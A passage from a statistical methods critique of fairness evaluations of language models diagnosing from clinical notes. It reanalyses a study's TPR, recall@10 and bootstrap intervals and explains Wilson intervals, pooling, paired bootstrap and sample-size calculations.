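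The evaluator should therefore choose a few important diagnoses in advance and report each one separately, with a pooled rate as a summary. If the evaluator also averages the rates across diagnoses, every group's average should cover the same diagnoses. For example, if no Asian patient in the sample has leukaemia, that group has no TPR for leukaemia, so the evaluator should drop leukaemia from every group's average. The evaluator should also print the formula, because a metric's name may not identify it. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that two formulas share one name for a score that combines precision and recall. Their results can differ by as much as 0.5, and they can rank models differently.

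### The effect of a fixed number of guesses

Koo's recall@10 and precision@10 score each patient on ten guesses, however many diagnoses the patient has. With 46 categories, this is what happens to two patients:

| | Patient with 5 diagnoses | Patient with 15 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses out of ten | 4 | 7 |
| Recall (TPR) | 4/5 = 0.80 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| FPR | 6/41 = 0.15 | 3/31 = 0.10 |
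| Precision | 4/10 = 0.40 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Recall with the best possible guesses | 5/5 = 1.00 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| FPR with the best possible guesses | 5/41 = 0.12 | 0/31 = 0.00 |

In the last two rows, even a model that could identify every diagnosis would have to make five wrong predictions for the first patient and leave out five diagnoses for the second. If one group consisted of patients like the first and another of patients like the second, this model would violate equalized odds. A perfect model is guaranteed to pass the test only if it can flag exactly as many conditions as each patient has.

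Koo's age groups show the pattern. These are Gemini's results on clean notes, with a rough estimate of the number of diagnoses per patient (ten times precision divided by recall):

| Age | Recall@10 | Precision@10 | Estimated diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–40 | 0.538 | 0.296 | 5.5 |
| 41–60 | 0.478 | 0.370 | 7.7 |
| 61 and over | 0.465 | 0.427 | 9.2 |

Older patients have more diagnoses, which largely explains both their lower recall and their higher precision.

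The same estimate is about 8.4 for White patients, 7.9 for Black patients, 7.3 for Asian patients and 7.2 for Hispanic patients. This helps explain White patients' low recall. Asian patients have the second-highest recall of the six groups and the lowest precision, so a reader could use Koo's tables to argue either that the model favours them or that it neglects them.

Comparing each group's corrupted results with its own clean ones does not fully solve the problem. If corruption makes the model lose one correct guess, recall falls by 0.20 for a patient with five diagnoses but by only 0.07 for a patient with fifteen. At each group's estimated average number of diagnoses, one lost guess lowers recall by about 0.14 for a Hispanic patient and about 0.12 for a White patient. This difference could explain some of the larger swings that Koo observed in minority groups, even if corruption changed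 the same number of guesses for every patient.

A better design is to have the model answer yes or no for every category, which gives an ordinary true positive rate and false positive rate for each. For existing results, the evaluator can compare racial groups among patients with similar numbers of diagnoses.

### The puzzle in Koo's fairness tables

The TPR and recall are two names for one quantity, yet Koo reports them as very different numbers. These are Gemini's results on clean notes:

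| Group | Recall@10 | Precision@10 | Published "TPR" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4698 | 0.3939 | 0.0777 |
| Black | 0.5038 | 0.3973 | 0.0809 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 0.5172 | 0.3725 | 0.0745 |
| Other | 0.4819 | 0.3796 | 0.0721 |
| Asian | 0.5093 | 0.3714 | 0.0732 |
| Unknown | 0.4758 | 0.3775 | 0.0714 |

A different averaging method could explain a moderate difference between the two figures, but hardly a sixfold one. The contradiction is even clearer in Koo's test with the 17 broad headings as labels, where GPT-4o-mini's recall for patients aged 18 to 40 is 0.9868 but the figure in the fairness row is 0.0528.

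The published "TPR" is nearly proportional to precision, at 0.19 to 0.20 times precision in every racial and age group. Gemini's "TPR" rises from 0.057 in the youngest age group to 0.085 in the oldest, and its precision rises too, while its recall falls. Since precision@10 is the number of hits divided by ten, the "TPR" is most likely also hits divided by some fixed total, when it should be hits divided by the number of diagnoses the patient actually has.

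This inference from the printed numbers doesn't fully explain them, because the total would have to be about 51 for Gemini but 61 for GPT-4o-mini, and neither matches the 46 categories. The code Koo released should show how the figure was calculated, and it is worth checking before building on these tables.

The mistake, if it is one, reverses some of the racial comparisons. Gemini finds a smaller share of diagnoses in Hispanic and Asian patients than in White patients according to the "TPR" column, but a larger share according to recall. Koo also writes that the fairness measures corroborate the instability seen in recall and precision. If the "TPR" is precision on another scale, it adds no new information and so cannot corroborate that instability.

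Koo's evidence that the proposed method makes predictions fairer has another weakness. In the table comparing versions of the method, the "fairness" score for patients aged 18 to 40 is the published "TPR" for that group, but measuring fairness requires comparing groups. For patients of unknown race, the table gives 0.0488 on clean notes and 0.0486 with OCR errors. The appendix lists those values for White patients and gives 0.0476 and 0.0484 for patients of unknown race, so this may be a copying error.

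The published FPRs also seem too low for ten guesses per patient, which would give Gemini an FPR of about 0.16 for White patients, while Koo reports 0.0593. The models may have made fewer guesses, since Koo's instruction was to list every applicable category, with no set number, and the sample answer contains six. The published FPRs would fit answers of about six categories from Gemini and four or five from GPT-4o-mini. If so, random answers of the same length would find only 10% to 13% of the correct categories, not the 22% expected from ten guesses, and both models did better relative to chance than the ten-guess comparison suggests. Short answers would still put patients with many diagnoses at a disadvantage in recall.

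### Useless models that look fair

A model that never flags anyone has a TPR and FPR of 0 in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds. A model that flags everyone also satisfies it, as does one that ignores the notes and flags a random fifth of patients. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that such trivial solutions always exist.

In practice, language models can come close to giving every patient the same cautious answer. Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) call such models "clinically inert" in *mFARM* and warn that they seem fair only because their answers don't vary. One of the paper's tasks asks whether an emergency patient needs immediate help, and the correct answer is yes for half the patients. A model that always answered yes would be right half the time and show no racial gap.

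Corrupted notes can shrink the gap between groups by making a model worse for everyone. Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.80 for group A and 0.70 for group B on clean notes, and the notes then become so garbled that it flags nobody. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to zero, so a report that gave only gaps would show an improvement in fairness. Reporting the rates as well would show that both TPRs had fallen to zero. If the TPR minus the FPR is near zero in a group, the model can hardly tell that group's ill patients from its well ones.

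Some researchers use a single score that rewards accuracy and penalises gaps between groups. Bhosale and colleagues divide average performance by one plus the gap. The model with TPRs of 0.80 and 0.70 would score 0.75/1.10, or 0.68. A model with a TPR of 0.69 in both groups would score 0.69 and rank higher, although it finds fewer ill patients in each group.

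## Putting bootstrap intervals around each group's rates

On the corrupted notes in the heart failure example, the model finds 68 of group B's 100 ill patients, a TPR of 0.68. If a different 1,000 patients had come to the hospital, the TPR could easily have been 0.63 or 0.72. A bootstrap interval estimates how much a rate might vary just because different patients came.

### Redrawing the patients

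The evaluator builds the interval separately for each group. For group B, the steps are:

1. Draw 1,000 patients at random from the group's 1,000, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients turn up two or three times, and about 37% never turn up.
2. Compute the TPR among the drawn patients, counting anyone who turned up twice as two people. One redraw might contain 104 ill patients, 69 of them flagged, for a TPR of 0.66.
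3. Do this 5,000 times.
4. Sort the 5,000 rates and discard the lowest 125 and the highest 125. The remaining rates span the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, which is the 95% interval.

Group B's interval on the corrupted notes runs from about 0.59 to 0.77. Group A has 300 ill patients and a TPR of 0.76, and its interval is narrower, from about 0.71 to 0.81. (An interval for the change between clean and corrupted notes takes a further step, because both rates come from the same patients.)

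The 95% means that if many evaluators each took a fresh sample of patients and followed these steps, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate, provided there are enough cases.

Redrawing takes almost no computation because it uses stored predictions instead of running the model again. More redraws make the ends of the interval steadier but do not make it narrower. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* (Goodman-Meza, Martinello and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 redraws, and *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of early warning software, used 5,000.

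An evaluator should report how many times they resampled, what they resampled, whether they did so within each group, and how they chose the ends of the interval. Koo reports resampling patient data to get 95% intervals but doesn't give the number of resamples, the type of interval, or whether the resampling was done within each racial group. The tables give only relative widths, meaning the width of each interval divided by the estimate. Readers can calculate approximate ends by assuming that the estimate lies in the middle. Gemini's recall for Asian patients on clean notes was 0.5093 with a relative width of 0.1004, so the interval was roughly 0.48 to 0.53.

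### Why the patient is the unit

One patient may contribute several notes, several diagnoses and, in a corruption experiment, several damaged copies of the same note. A model's predictions for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. If it misreads a doctor's shorthand for heart failure in one of the patient's notes, it will probably misread it in the others too.

Suppose 50 ill patients have four notes each, and the model gets either all four right or all four wrong. It succeeds for 40 patients, so the TPR is 0.80 whether the evaluator counts notes or patients. Resampling the 200 notes gives an interval of about 0.75 to 0.85. Resampling the 50 patients gives about 0.69 to 0.91. This interval is twice as wide, and it is the correct one because the other three notes from each patient add no information.

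Real data usually fall between this extreme and full independence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared the two calculations on tests in which several questions share a passage of text. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test but increased it by only 10% on another. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) had an AI model play 500 survey respondents, many of whom received identical prompts. Redrawing prompts instead of respondents made the typical interval 2.27 times as wide.

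The evaluator therefore draws patients and takes everything that belongs to each one. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which tests models on decisions at several points in a patient's record, does this. So does *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), where each of 3,434 people contributed three predictions. For a TPR, its formula amounts to

TPR in one redraw = sum of (times drawn × cases found) / sum of (times drawn × cases present)

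with both sums running over all patients in the group. The bottom of the fraction changes from one redraw to the next, because some redraws happen to contain more ill patients than others.

When a bootstrap sample includes the same patient twice, software that groups records by patient number may mistakenly merge the two copies into one. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a statistics tutorial, gives each copy a new identifier to prevent this.

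### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap interval accounts for chance in which patients were sampled, but not for wrong labels. In the earlier kidney disease example, overlooked diagnoses raised group B's measured TPR to 0.93 when the true rate was 0.80. The 95% interval around 0.93 runs from about 0.89 to 0.97, which excludes the true rate. A larger sample with the same labelling problem would give a narrower interval, still around 0.93.

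Having clinicians review charts corrects the labels but leaves fewer labelled patients, which widens the interval. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* partly addresses this by estimating the TPR gap between two groups from a small labelled sample and many unlabelled records. Its simulations used 1,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled records.

The interval also doesn't account for differences between hospitals. Koo's patients all come from one hospital in Boston, so resampling them can't show how the models would perform with another hospital's templates, scanners or patients.

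Miller separates the variation in scores that comes from the choice of test questions from the variation that comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. An interval from a single run includes some of both, but it can't show how much of its width is due to the model. It also doesn't cover anything that would shift the whole run, such as an update by the model's supplier. For the same reason, *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) trained its image-editing model three times and reported the variation between versions separately from the patient intervals.

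### Does group size explain Koo's wide intervals?

Koo reports wider intervals for minority groups than for White patients and writes that the differences persist "even after controlling for cohort size". The paper does not describe how it controlled for size, but its tables are detailed enough for readers to run their own check.

For an average over n patients, the relative width is approximately

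relative width = 3.92 × (standard deviation / mean) / √n

where the standard deviation measures how much individual patients' scores differ. If the scores are equally spread out in two groups, relative to their means, then only √n matters, and a group a quarter of the size has an interval twice as wide. White patients outnumber Asian patients by 23.9 to 1 in Koo's sample, and the square root of 23.9 is 4.89, so size alone should make the Asian interval 4.89 times as wide.

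The table applies this to Gemini's published TPR, starting from the White patients' width of 0.0284 on clean notes.

| Group | Patients | Width predicted from size | Reported width, clean notes | Reported widths, corrupted notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,742 | (starting point) | 0.028 | 0.028 to 0.029 |
| Black | 1,153 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.064 to 0.067 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 381 | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.112 to 0.118 |
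| Other | 263 | 0.133 | 0.131 | 0.125 to 0.138 |
| Asian | 240 | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.146 to 0.156 |
| Unknown | 221 | 0.145 | 0.147 | 0.143 to 0.154 |

The predictions are very close, with the largest miss, 5%, for Asian patients. Koo's "TPR" probably isn't a true positive rate, but that doesn't affect this comparison, because dividing every score by the wrong total leaves the relative width unchanged. The other columns show the same pattern. Koo reports four measures for each of two models, which makes 40 predictions for the five smaller groups on clean notes. The reported widths are on average 1% wider than group size predicts, and none differs from its prediction by more than 12%.

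Corruption barely changed the interval widths. Averaged over the four kinds of corruption, the TPR intervals for the five smaller groups were between 2% narrower and 6% wider than on clean notes, across both models. Differences of that size may come from the bootstrap resampling. Even for White patients, the width of Gemini's TPR interval ranged from 0.0197 to 0.0212 across the five versions of the notes.

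So the published widths reflect group size and don't support Koo's claim that minority groups are unstable for some further reason. Koo treats width as a property of the model, but it measures how precisely the study estimated a rate. Corruption could still harm some groups more than others, since a group's recall could fall by ten points with no change in the width of its interval.

The same check can detect an excess, because it finds one for age. Scaling from the width for patients over 60 predicts a relative width of 0.043 for Gemini's recall among patients aged 18 to 40, but Koo reports 0.052. Koo attributes this to an imbalance in the models' training data. A simpler explanation is that younger patients have fewer diagnoses, so each correct guess changes their recall more. Corruption is not the main cause, since the excess is already present on clean notes and the widths on corrupted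 notes are only slightly larger (0.053 to 0.055).

Anyone with the patient-level results could control for group size by picking 240 White patients at random, computing the interval, and repeating this a few hundred times. They could then check whether the width of the Asian patients' interval falls within the range of widths from these samples.

### Intervals when a group has few cases

Koo's averages use every patient in a group, but the TPR for a single disease uses only the patients who have it. Goodman-Meza and colleagues had eight language models look for signs of injecting drug use in 859 discharge summaries from a hospital in Sydney. These are the best model's results for two groups:

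| Group | Patients | Who inject drugs | TPR | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal and/or Torres Strait Islander | 76 | 35 | 0.886 | 0.757 to 0.977 |
| Aged 52 or over | 416 | 28 | 0.536 | 0.333 to 0.714 |

The group of 416 has a much wider interval because it has fewer cases and because a rate near one half is harder to estimate precisely than a rate near one.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few cases, most obviously when it produces an interval with no width. The best model in Sydney recognised all 15 patients who were taking buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid dependence. Resampling 15 successes can only produce more successes, so the reported interval is 1.000 to 1.000. Taken literally, this would mean that the model can never miss such a patient.

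*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example from US census data. A model predicted who had a high income, and one group consisted of two girls under 18. The model predicted a high income for neither, so the group's rate was zero in every redraw. The bootstrap interval for the difference from everyone else ran from −0.204 to −0.192, a width of about one percentage point despite the tiny sample. A Bayesian method that starts by treating all rates as equally plausible gave an interval from −0.190 to 0.488.

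If a redraw contains nobody with the disease, the TPR is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. This happens in about 37% of redraws when a group has one case and 5% when it has three, but almost never when it has twelve. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* skipped such redraws when it computed a related score. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for examining how a model performs in different groups, instead redraws the patients with and without the condition separately when cases are scarce, so that each redraw has the original number of each. That makes the calculation possible but doesn't add any patients.

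The bootstrap interval may also be too narrow, even when it looks reasonable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) generated 80,000 artificial test results from models whose true accuracy they knew, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per test, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With few questions, both the bootstrap and the standard textbook formula produced intervals that contained it much less often than they should. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

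The Wilson interval did well at every size. For a rate p based on n cases, it is

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula pulls the centre towards one half, strongly when n is small, and always leaves some width. For a disease that affects 5% of Koo's patients, with about 12 cases among Asian patients and 287 among White patients, the two methods compare like this:

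| Cases found | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| 9 of 12 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.47 to 0.91 |
| 215 of 287 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

For the 15 buprenorphine patients, the Wilson interval is 0.80 to 1.00.

A hospital that wants one TPR for one disease, with one prediction per patient, should use the Wilson interval. It is at least as good as the bootstrap at every sample size, and common statistical software includes it. Miller also considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, and Ferrara and colleagues found that in larger groups the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as a formula.

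The bootstrap is useful for rates that the Wilson interval can't handle, such as a TPR pooled over several diagnoses per patient, or Koo's recall@10, where each patient's score is a fraction. But it needs a reasonable number of patients. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method when any of the counts behind a comparison falls below 30, and in their tests the results changed little for cut-offs above about 20. Bowyer and colleagues found that when samples were small and several answers belonged to the same patient, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping by patient gave reliable intervals.

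### Koo's results for single diseases

Koo's most alarming numbers are for single diseases, and they come without intervals. They are measurements of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off for flagging patients by the model's risk score. Lowering the cut-off flags more patients, which usually raises recall and reduces precision. A perfect model has an AUPRC of 1, and a model that guesses at random scores about the share of patients who have the disease, which may be 0.01 for a rare cancer.

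These are GPT-4o-mini's scores for two cancer categories among patients aged 18 to 40:

| Notes | Blood and endocrine cancers | Cancers of other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.365 | 0.134 |
| Missing laboratory values | 0.209 | 0.100 |
| Duplication | 0.307 | 0.090 |
| OCR errors | 0.203 | 0.177 |
| Homophone swaps | 0.230 | 0.114 |

OCR errors apparently cut the first score by 44%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,108 patients in this age group have one of these cancers, and without that number we can't tell whether the drop is alarming.

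Koo's models only list the categories they expect, without risk scores. If the paper used the most common way of computing the area, the score for such yes-or-no answers is

AUPRC = recall × precision + (1 − recall) × share of patients with the disease

Suppose ten of the young patients have a blood or endocrine cancer. On clean notes, the model flags ten people and is right about six, so recall and precision are both 0.6 and the score is 0.364. On notes with OCR errors, it flags eight people and is right about four, and the score is 0.205. These scores nearly match the published values, and the whole drop comes from two patients. With 30 cases instead of ten, the same drop would take six patients and be harder to dismiss.

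The score for these cancers fell under all four corruptions, but these falls are not independent evidence, because all four comparisons use the same clean score. If the model got two or three patients right by chance on the clean notes, every corrupted version will look worse. The scores in the second column also vary widely, rising by a third with OCR errors and falling by a third with duplicated notes.

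The effect may be real, and cancer in young adults is serious enough to justify checking. The first step would be to publish the number of cases and how many the model found with each version of the notes. For an interval, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts from the counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. When they tested it on F1, another score that combines precision and recall, it gave reliable intervals where the bootstrap's were too narrow. It would also work for the formula above.

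### Why the largest gap is too large

The difference between the highest and lowest group rates overstates unfairness on average, because chance has usually pushed the highest rate up and the lowest rate down. This bias is larger when the groups are smaller.

The bias can be large at Koo's group sizes. If a disease affects 5% of every group, the six groups would have between 11 and 287 cases each. With a model whose true TPR is 0.75 for every group, the expected difference between the highest and lowest measured TPR is about 0.25, although the true difference is zero. If the disease affects 20% of every group, the expected difference is about 0.13.

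*Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (Yuan, Tamo and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy for six age groups, from 0.635 for patients aged 17 or under to 0.364 for those over 60. The oldest group has four people, and the paper describes such results as volatile. Without that group, the largest gap shrinks from 0.27 to 0.14.

Bootstrap intervals do not fix the tendency of summaries such as the largest gap between groups to exaggerate differences. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied several of these summaries and found that all of them have this problem. They looked most closely at the variance of the rates across groups, which would be zero if a model served every group equally. In 1,000 simulated trials with 100 groups, each with a true accuracy of 0.8, the 95% bootstrap interval for the variance never contained the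 true value of zero.

The measured rates already differ by chance because each group is a sample, and each bootstrap redraw adds more noise. In a summary that can only be zero or positive, such as the largest gap between groups, all this noise shows up as apparent unfairness. An interval for the largest gap will therefore almost never include zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a disparity.

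Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the part that chance explains:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average squared standard error of the rates

They subtract roughly twice as much within the bootstrap, to allow for both layers of noise. The resulting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of trials. On the census data that Ferrara and colleagues later used, the uncorrected method showed clear differences in TPR between racial groups and between age groups. After the correction, both differences could plausibly be zero.

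This is a good tool for ranking many models or searching many groups, but a variance doesn't show which group is worse off. With six racial groups, it is better to choose the comparisons in advance, such as each minority group against White patients, and give an interval for each one. Subtracting the largest gap on clean notes from the largest gap on corrupted notes is not a reliable fix, because the biases in the two gaps may not cancel. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) makes this point about the similar problem of comparing a model before and after an update.

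### Borrowing information from other groups

Some groups will be too small for any of these intervals to be useful. A Wilson interval from 0.47 to 0.91 is honest, but a hospital can't do much with it. One option is a model that pools information across groups, known to statisticians as a random-effects or hierarchical model. It estimates each group's rate as a compromise between the group's own data and the overall average:

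estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + the group's sampling variance)

Suppose the overall TPR is 0.75 and the true rates of different groups typically differ from it by about 0.05. If the model finds 6 of 12 cases in one group, w is 0.14 and the estimate is 0.72, so the observed rate of 0.50 has little effect on the estimate. If it finds 60 of 120, w is 0.62 and the estimate is 0.60.

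Pooling works best when there are many small groups and no strong reason to expect any one of them to be unusual, as when an evaluator splits patients by race, age and sex together. Its estimates are, on average, closer to the truth than the raw rates, and it prevents a tiny group from showing the largest disparity by chance. Lum and colleagues recommend that fairness researchers look at the older literature on pooling.

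However, pooling can hide the harm to a minority that the analysis is meant to detect. If the model really finds only half the cases in a group of 12, the pooled estimate of 0.72 is too high. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how much groups differ, and six groups provide little information about that. Ferrara and colleagues tried a related approach, using earlier data on the same group as a starting point. For the group of two girls, the interval shrank from (−0.190, 0.488) to (−0.236, 0.037) under one setting. Almost all of the added precision came from the earlier data, because data on two people can't provide it.

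An evaluator who pools should therefore report the group's raw counts and Wilson interval next to the pooled estimate. If the two conflict for a group the hospital is worried about, the remedy is to collect data on more patients from that group.

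## Testing whether corruption harms one group more than another

In the heart failure example, corruption lowers the TPR by 0.04 in group A and by 0.12 in group B, so the difference in effects is −0.08. To find out whether chance could explain that, the evaluator has to look at how each patient's result changed:

patient's change = score on corrupted notes − score on clean notes

difference in effects = average change in group B − average change in group A

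For a TPR, the averages cover only the ill patients. A patient's change is −1 if the model flagged them on the clean notes but not on the corrupted ones, +1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The FPR is calculated the same way over the well patients. With Koo's recall@10, a patient's change can be any fraction between −1 and +1.

The choice between differences and ratios can also change which group appears more harmed. Suppose corruption lowers the TPR from 0.80 to 0.72 in one group and from 0.40 to 0.34 in another. The model now misses eight more of every hundred true cases in the first group and six more in the second. But it loses 15% of the cases it used to find in the second group, compared with 10% in the first. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* discusses the same difficulty in clinical trials. Simple differences remain the better default, but the evaluator should commit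 to them before seeing the results.

### What separate intervals can't show

The width of a group's interval reflects how precisely the study estimated the group's rate, so it can't show whether corruption harmed the group. Two groups' rates may also differ even when their intervals overlap, as they do on the corrupted notes, where the intervals are 0.71 to 0.81 for group A and 0.59 to 0.77 for group B. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists treating overlap as evidence of no difference among the common misreadings of intervals. Suppose two groups' averages have the same standard error, s, and differ by 3s. Each interval extends 1.96s from its average, so the two overlap. But the standard error of the difference is only 1.41s, so the difference is 2.1 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce a difference that large only about 3% of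 the time. The intervals for groups A and B also surround rates on corrupted notes, so they would reflect any gap that existed before the corruption.

A subtler mistake is to test each group separately and report that corruption "significantly" harmed one group but not the other. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary blood-pressure drug that cuts the risk of death by 27% among 500 older patients and by 29% among 260 younger ones. Only the older group's result is statistically significant, because the younger group is smaller. A direct test of whether the two effects differ gives a p-value of 0.89, so there is no sign that the drug's effect depends on age. An evaluator who tested 5,742 White patients and 240 Asian patients separately could make the same mistake in either direction.

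### The paired bootstrap

The evaluator can put an interval around the difference in effects itself, by extending the bootstrap already used for single rates:

1. Store each patient's clean and corrupted results together, along with any repeat runs or extra corrupted copies.
2. Redraw patients with replacement within group A, and separately within group B, keeping each group at its original size.
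3. Compute both groups' corruption effects from the redrawn patients, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

The result depends on how many individual predictions changed, which the TPRs alone don't reveal. Suppose the changes in the heart failure example were these:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 | 100 |
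| Found on clean notes, missed on corrupted | 20 | 15 |
| Missed on clean notes, found on corrupted | 8 | 3 |
| Corruption effect | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Approximate 95% interval | −0.07 to −0.01 | −0.20 to −0.04 |

The interval for the difference in effects runs from about −0.17 to +0.01. Corruption clearly harms both groups and probably harms group B more, but the interval just includes zero, so equal harm is still possible.

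Keeping the pairs together matters a great deal. If the evaluator redrew the clean and corrupted results separately, as if they came from different patients, the interval would run from −0.22 to +0.06. Miller gives a formula for the gain, intended for two models that answer the same questions, which applies equally to one model and two versions of the notes:

SE of the change = √(SE_clean² + SE_corrupted² − 2 × r × SE_clean × SE_corrupted)

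SE stands for standard error, and r is the correlation between patients' clean and corrupted scores. If the two standard errors are equal and r is 0.9, pairing cuts the standard error of the change by about two thirds. A study can therefore be too small to measure a group's TPR well and still measure how much corruption changes that TPR.

As with single rates, the bootstrap is unreliable with very few cases. If corruption changed none of the predictions for a group's 12 ill patients, the interval for that group would have zero width.

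### The changes in Koo's tables

Koo publishes average recall@10 for each group and each version of the notes, which is enough to calculate the differences in effects but not their intervals. These are the results for OCR errors, with White patients as the comparison group:

| Group | Gemini: effect | Gemini: difference from White | GPT-4o-mini: effect | GPT-4o-mini: difference from White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
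| White | +0.0031 | | −0.0017 | |
| Black | −0.0004 | −0.0035 | −0.0021 | −0.0004 |
| Hispanic/Latino | +0.0004 | −0.0027 | +0.0096 | +0.0113 |
| Other | −0.0073 | −0.0104 | +0.0105 | +0.0122 |
| Asian | −0.0002 | −0.0033 | −0.0014 | +0.0003 |
| Unknown | +0.0076 | +0.0045 | +0.0036 | +0.0053 |

Patients labelled Other have the largest difference with both models, but OCR errors appear to harm them with Gemini and help them with GPT-4o-mini. A reader who saw results from only one model might therefore draw the wrong conclusion about these patients.

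The results for the other corruptions are no more consistent. Comparing five smaller groups with White patients, under four corruptions and with two models, gives 40 differences. Nineteen are negative, meaning that the smaller group fared worse, 20 are positive and one is zero. Thirteen of the 20 differences with Gemini are negative, while 13 of the 20 with GPT-4o-mini are positive. The most suggestive result is that Gemini's differences for Black patients, the largest minority group, are negative under all four corruptions (−0.0035 to −0.0048). But all four differences use the same clean scores, so a small chance variation in one clean run could have produced the whole pattern, and the pattern does not appear with GPT-4o-mini.

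Koo is right that minority groups' scores fluctuate more than White patients' when the notes are corrupted, but group size alone would cause that. If individual patients' changes are equally variable in every group, the fluctuations should follow the same square-root rule as the interval widths. The next table applies this rule to changes in recall@10, starting from the White patients' typical change. A group's typical change is the root mean square of its eight changes (four corruptions for each of two models), in percentage points.

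| Group | Typical change | Predicted from group size |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.17 | (starting point) |
| Black | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Other | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Unknown | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Every smaller group fluctuated less than its size predicts, which removes the main reason for thinking that minority groups are unusually unstable. The estimate is rough because it rests on eight related changes per group, so it doesn't show that these groups are unusually stable.

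A proper test needs the recall for each patient on each version of the notes. Two groups can have the same average change even if no patient's result changed in one group and half the patients' results changed in the other, because gains and losses can cancel out. The paper doesn't include results for individual patients, so anyone who wants to run the test must get them from Koo or repeat the experiment.

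### How many patients a test needs

Without patient-level results, we have to assume a standard deviation for individual patients' changes in recall. Suppose it is 0.15. Koo's intervals imply that recall has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across patients, so the correlation between clean and corrupted scores would be about 0.7. The fluctuations in the last table suggest that the changes have a somewhat smaller standard deviation, perhaps 0.10.

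With 0.15, the 95% margin of error for the effect in a group of 263, the size of the Other group, is

1.96 × 0.15 / √263 = 0.018

That is more than twice the drop of 0.0073 that Gemini showed for these patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.01, the group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.01² = 1,764 patients

where 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5% and 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. For a difference in effects, this is enough only if the comparison group is so large that its own error is negligible. With Koo's 5,742 White patients, the smaller group would need about 2,550. At Koo's actual group sizes, the test could do this much:

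| Group compared with White | 95% margin for the difference in effects | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Black | ±0.009 | 0.014 |
| Hispanic/Latino | ±0.016 | 0.022 |
| Other | ±0.019 | 0.027 |
| Asian | ±0.019 | 0.028 |
| Unknown | ±0.020 | 0.029 |

All 40 differences in Koo's results are within these margins. If the standard deviation were 0.10, only the gain for Hispanic patients with GPT-4o-mini and OCR errors would fall outside. Chance alone would put about two of the 40 outside, on average.

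Detecting small differences takes a lot of data, even in simpler comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared each of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question test, with the one ranked just below it. Five or six of the nine comparisons remained unresolved after it accounted for correlation between questions on the same subject.

Drawing random samples of White patients, each the size of a minority group, can also help test corruption effects. If the standard deviation is 0.15, about 95% of random samples of 263 White patients would have a Gemini effect between −0.015 and +0.021 with OCR errors, a range that includes the −0.0073 for Other patients. An effect outside the range would need an explanation, but the explanation might not be race. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025)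 explains that groups can differ in performance solely because they differ in something else, such as age, in which case the performance difference disappears once that factor has the same distribution in each group. The White samples should therefore match the minority group's ages and numbers of diagnoses.

### Showing that there is no important difference

If the interval for the difference in effects includes zero, the study may have been too small to detect a difference, so the result isn't evidence that corruption affects the groups equally. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials rarely have enough patients to detect differences between subgroups, so a test that finds no difference can give a false sense of consistency.

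Some fairness methods mistakenly treat a failure to detect a disparity as evidence that there is none. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for the groups' disparities contain zero. Under that rule, a hospital could improve its chance of certification by testing the model on fewer patients, because smaller samples give wider intervals, which are more likely to contain zero.

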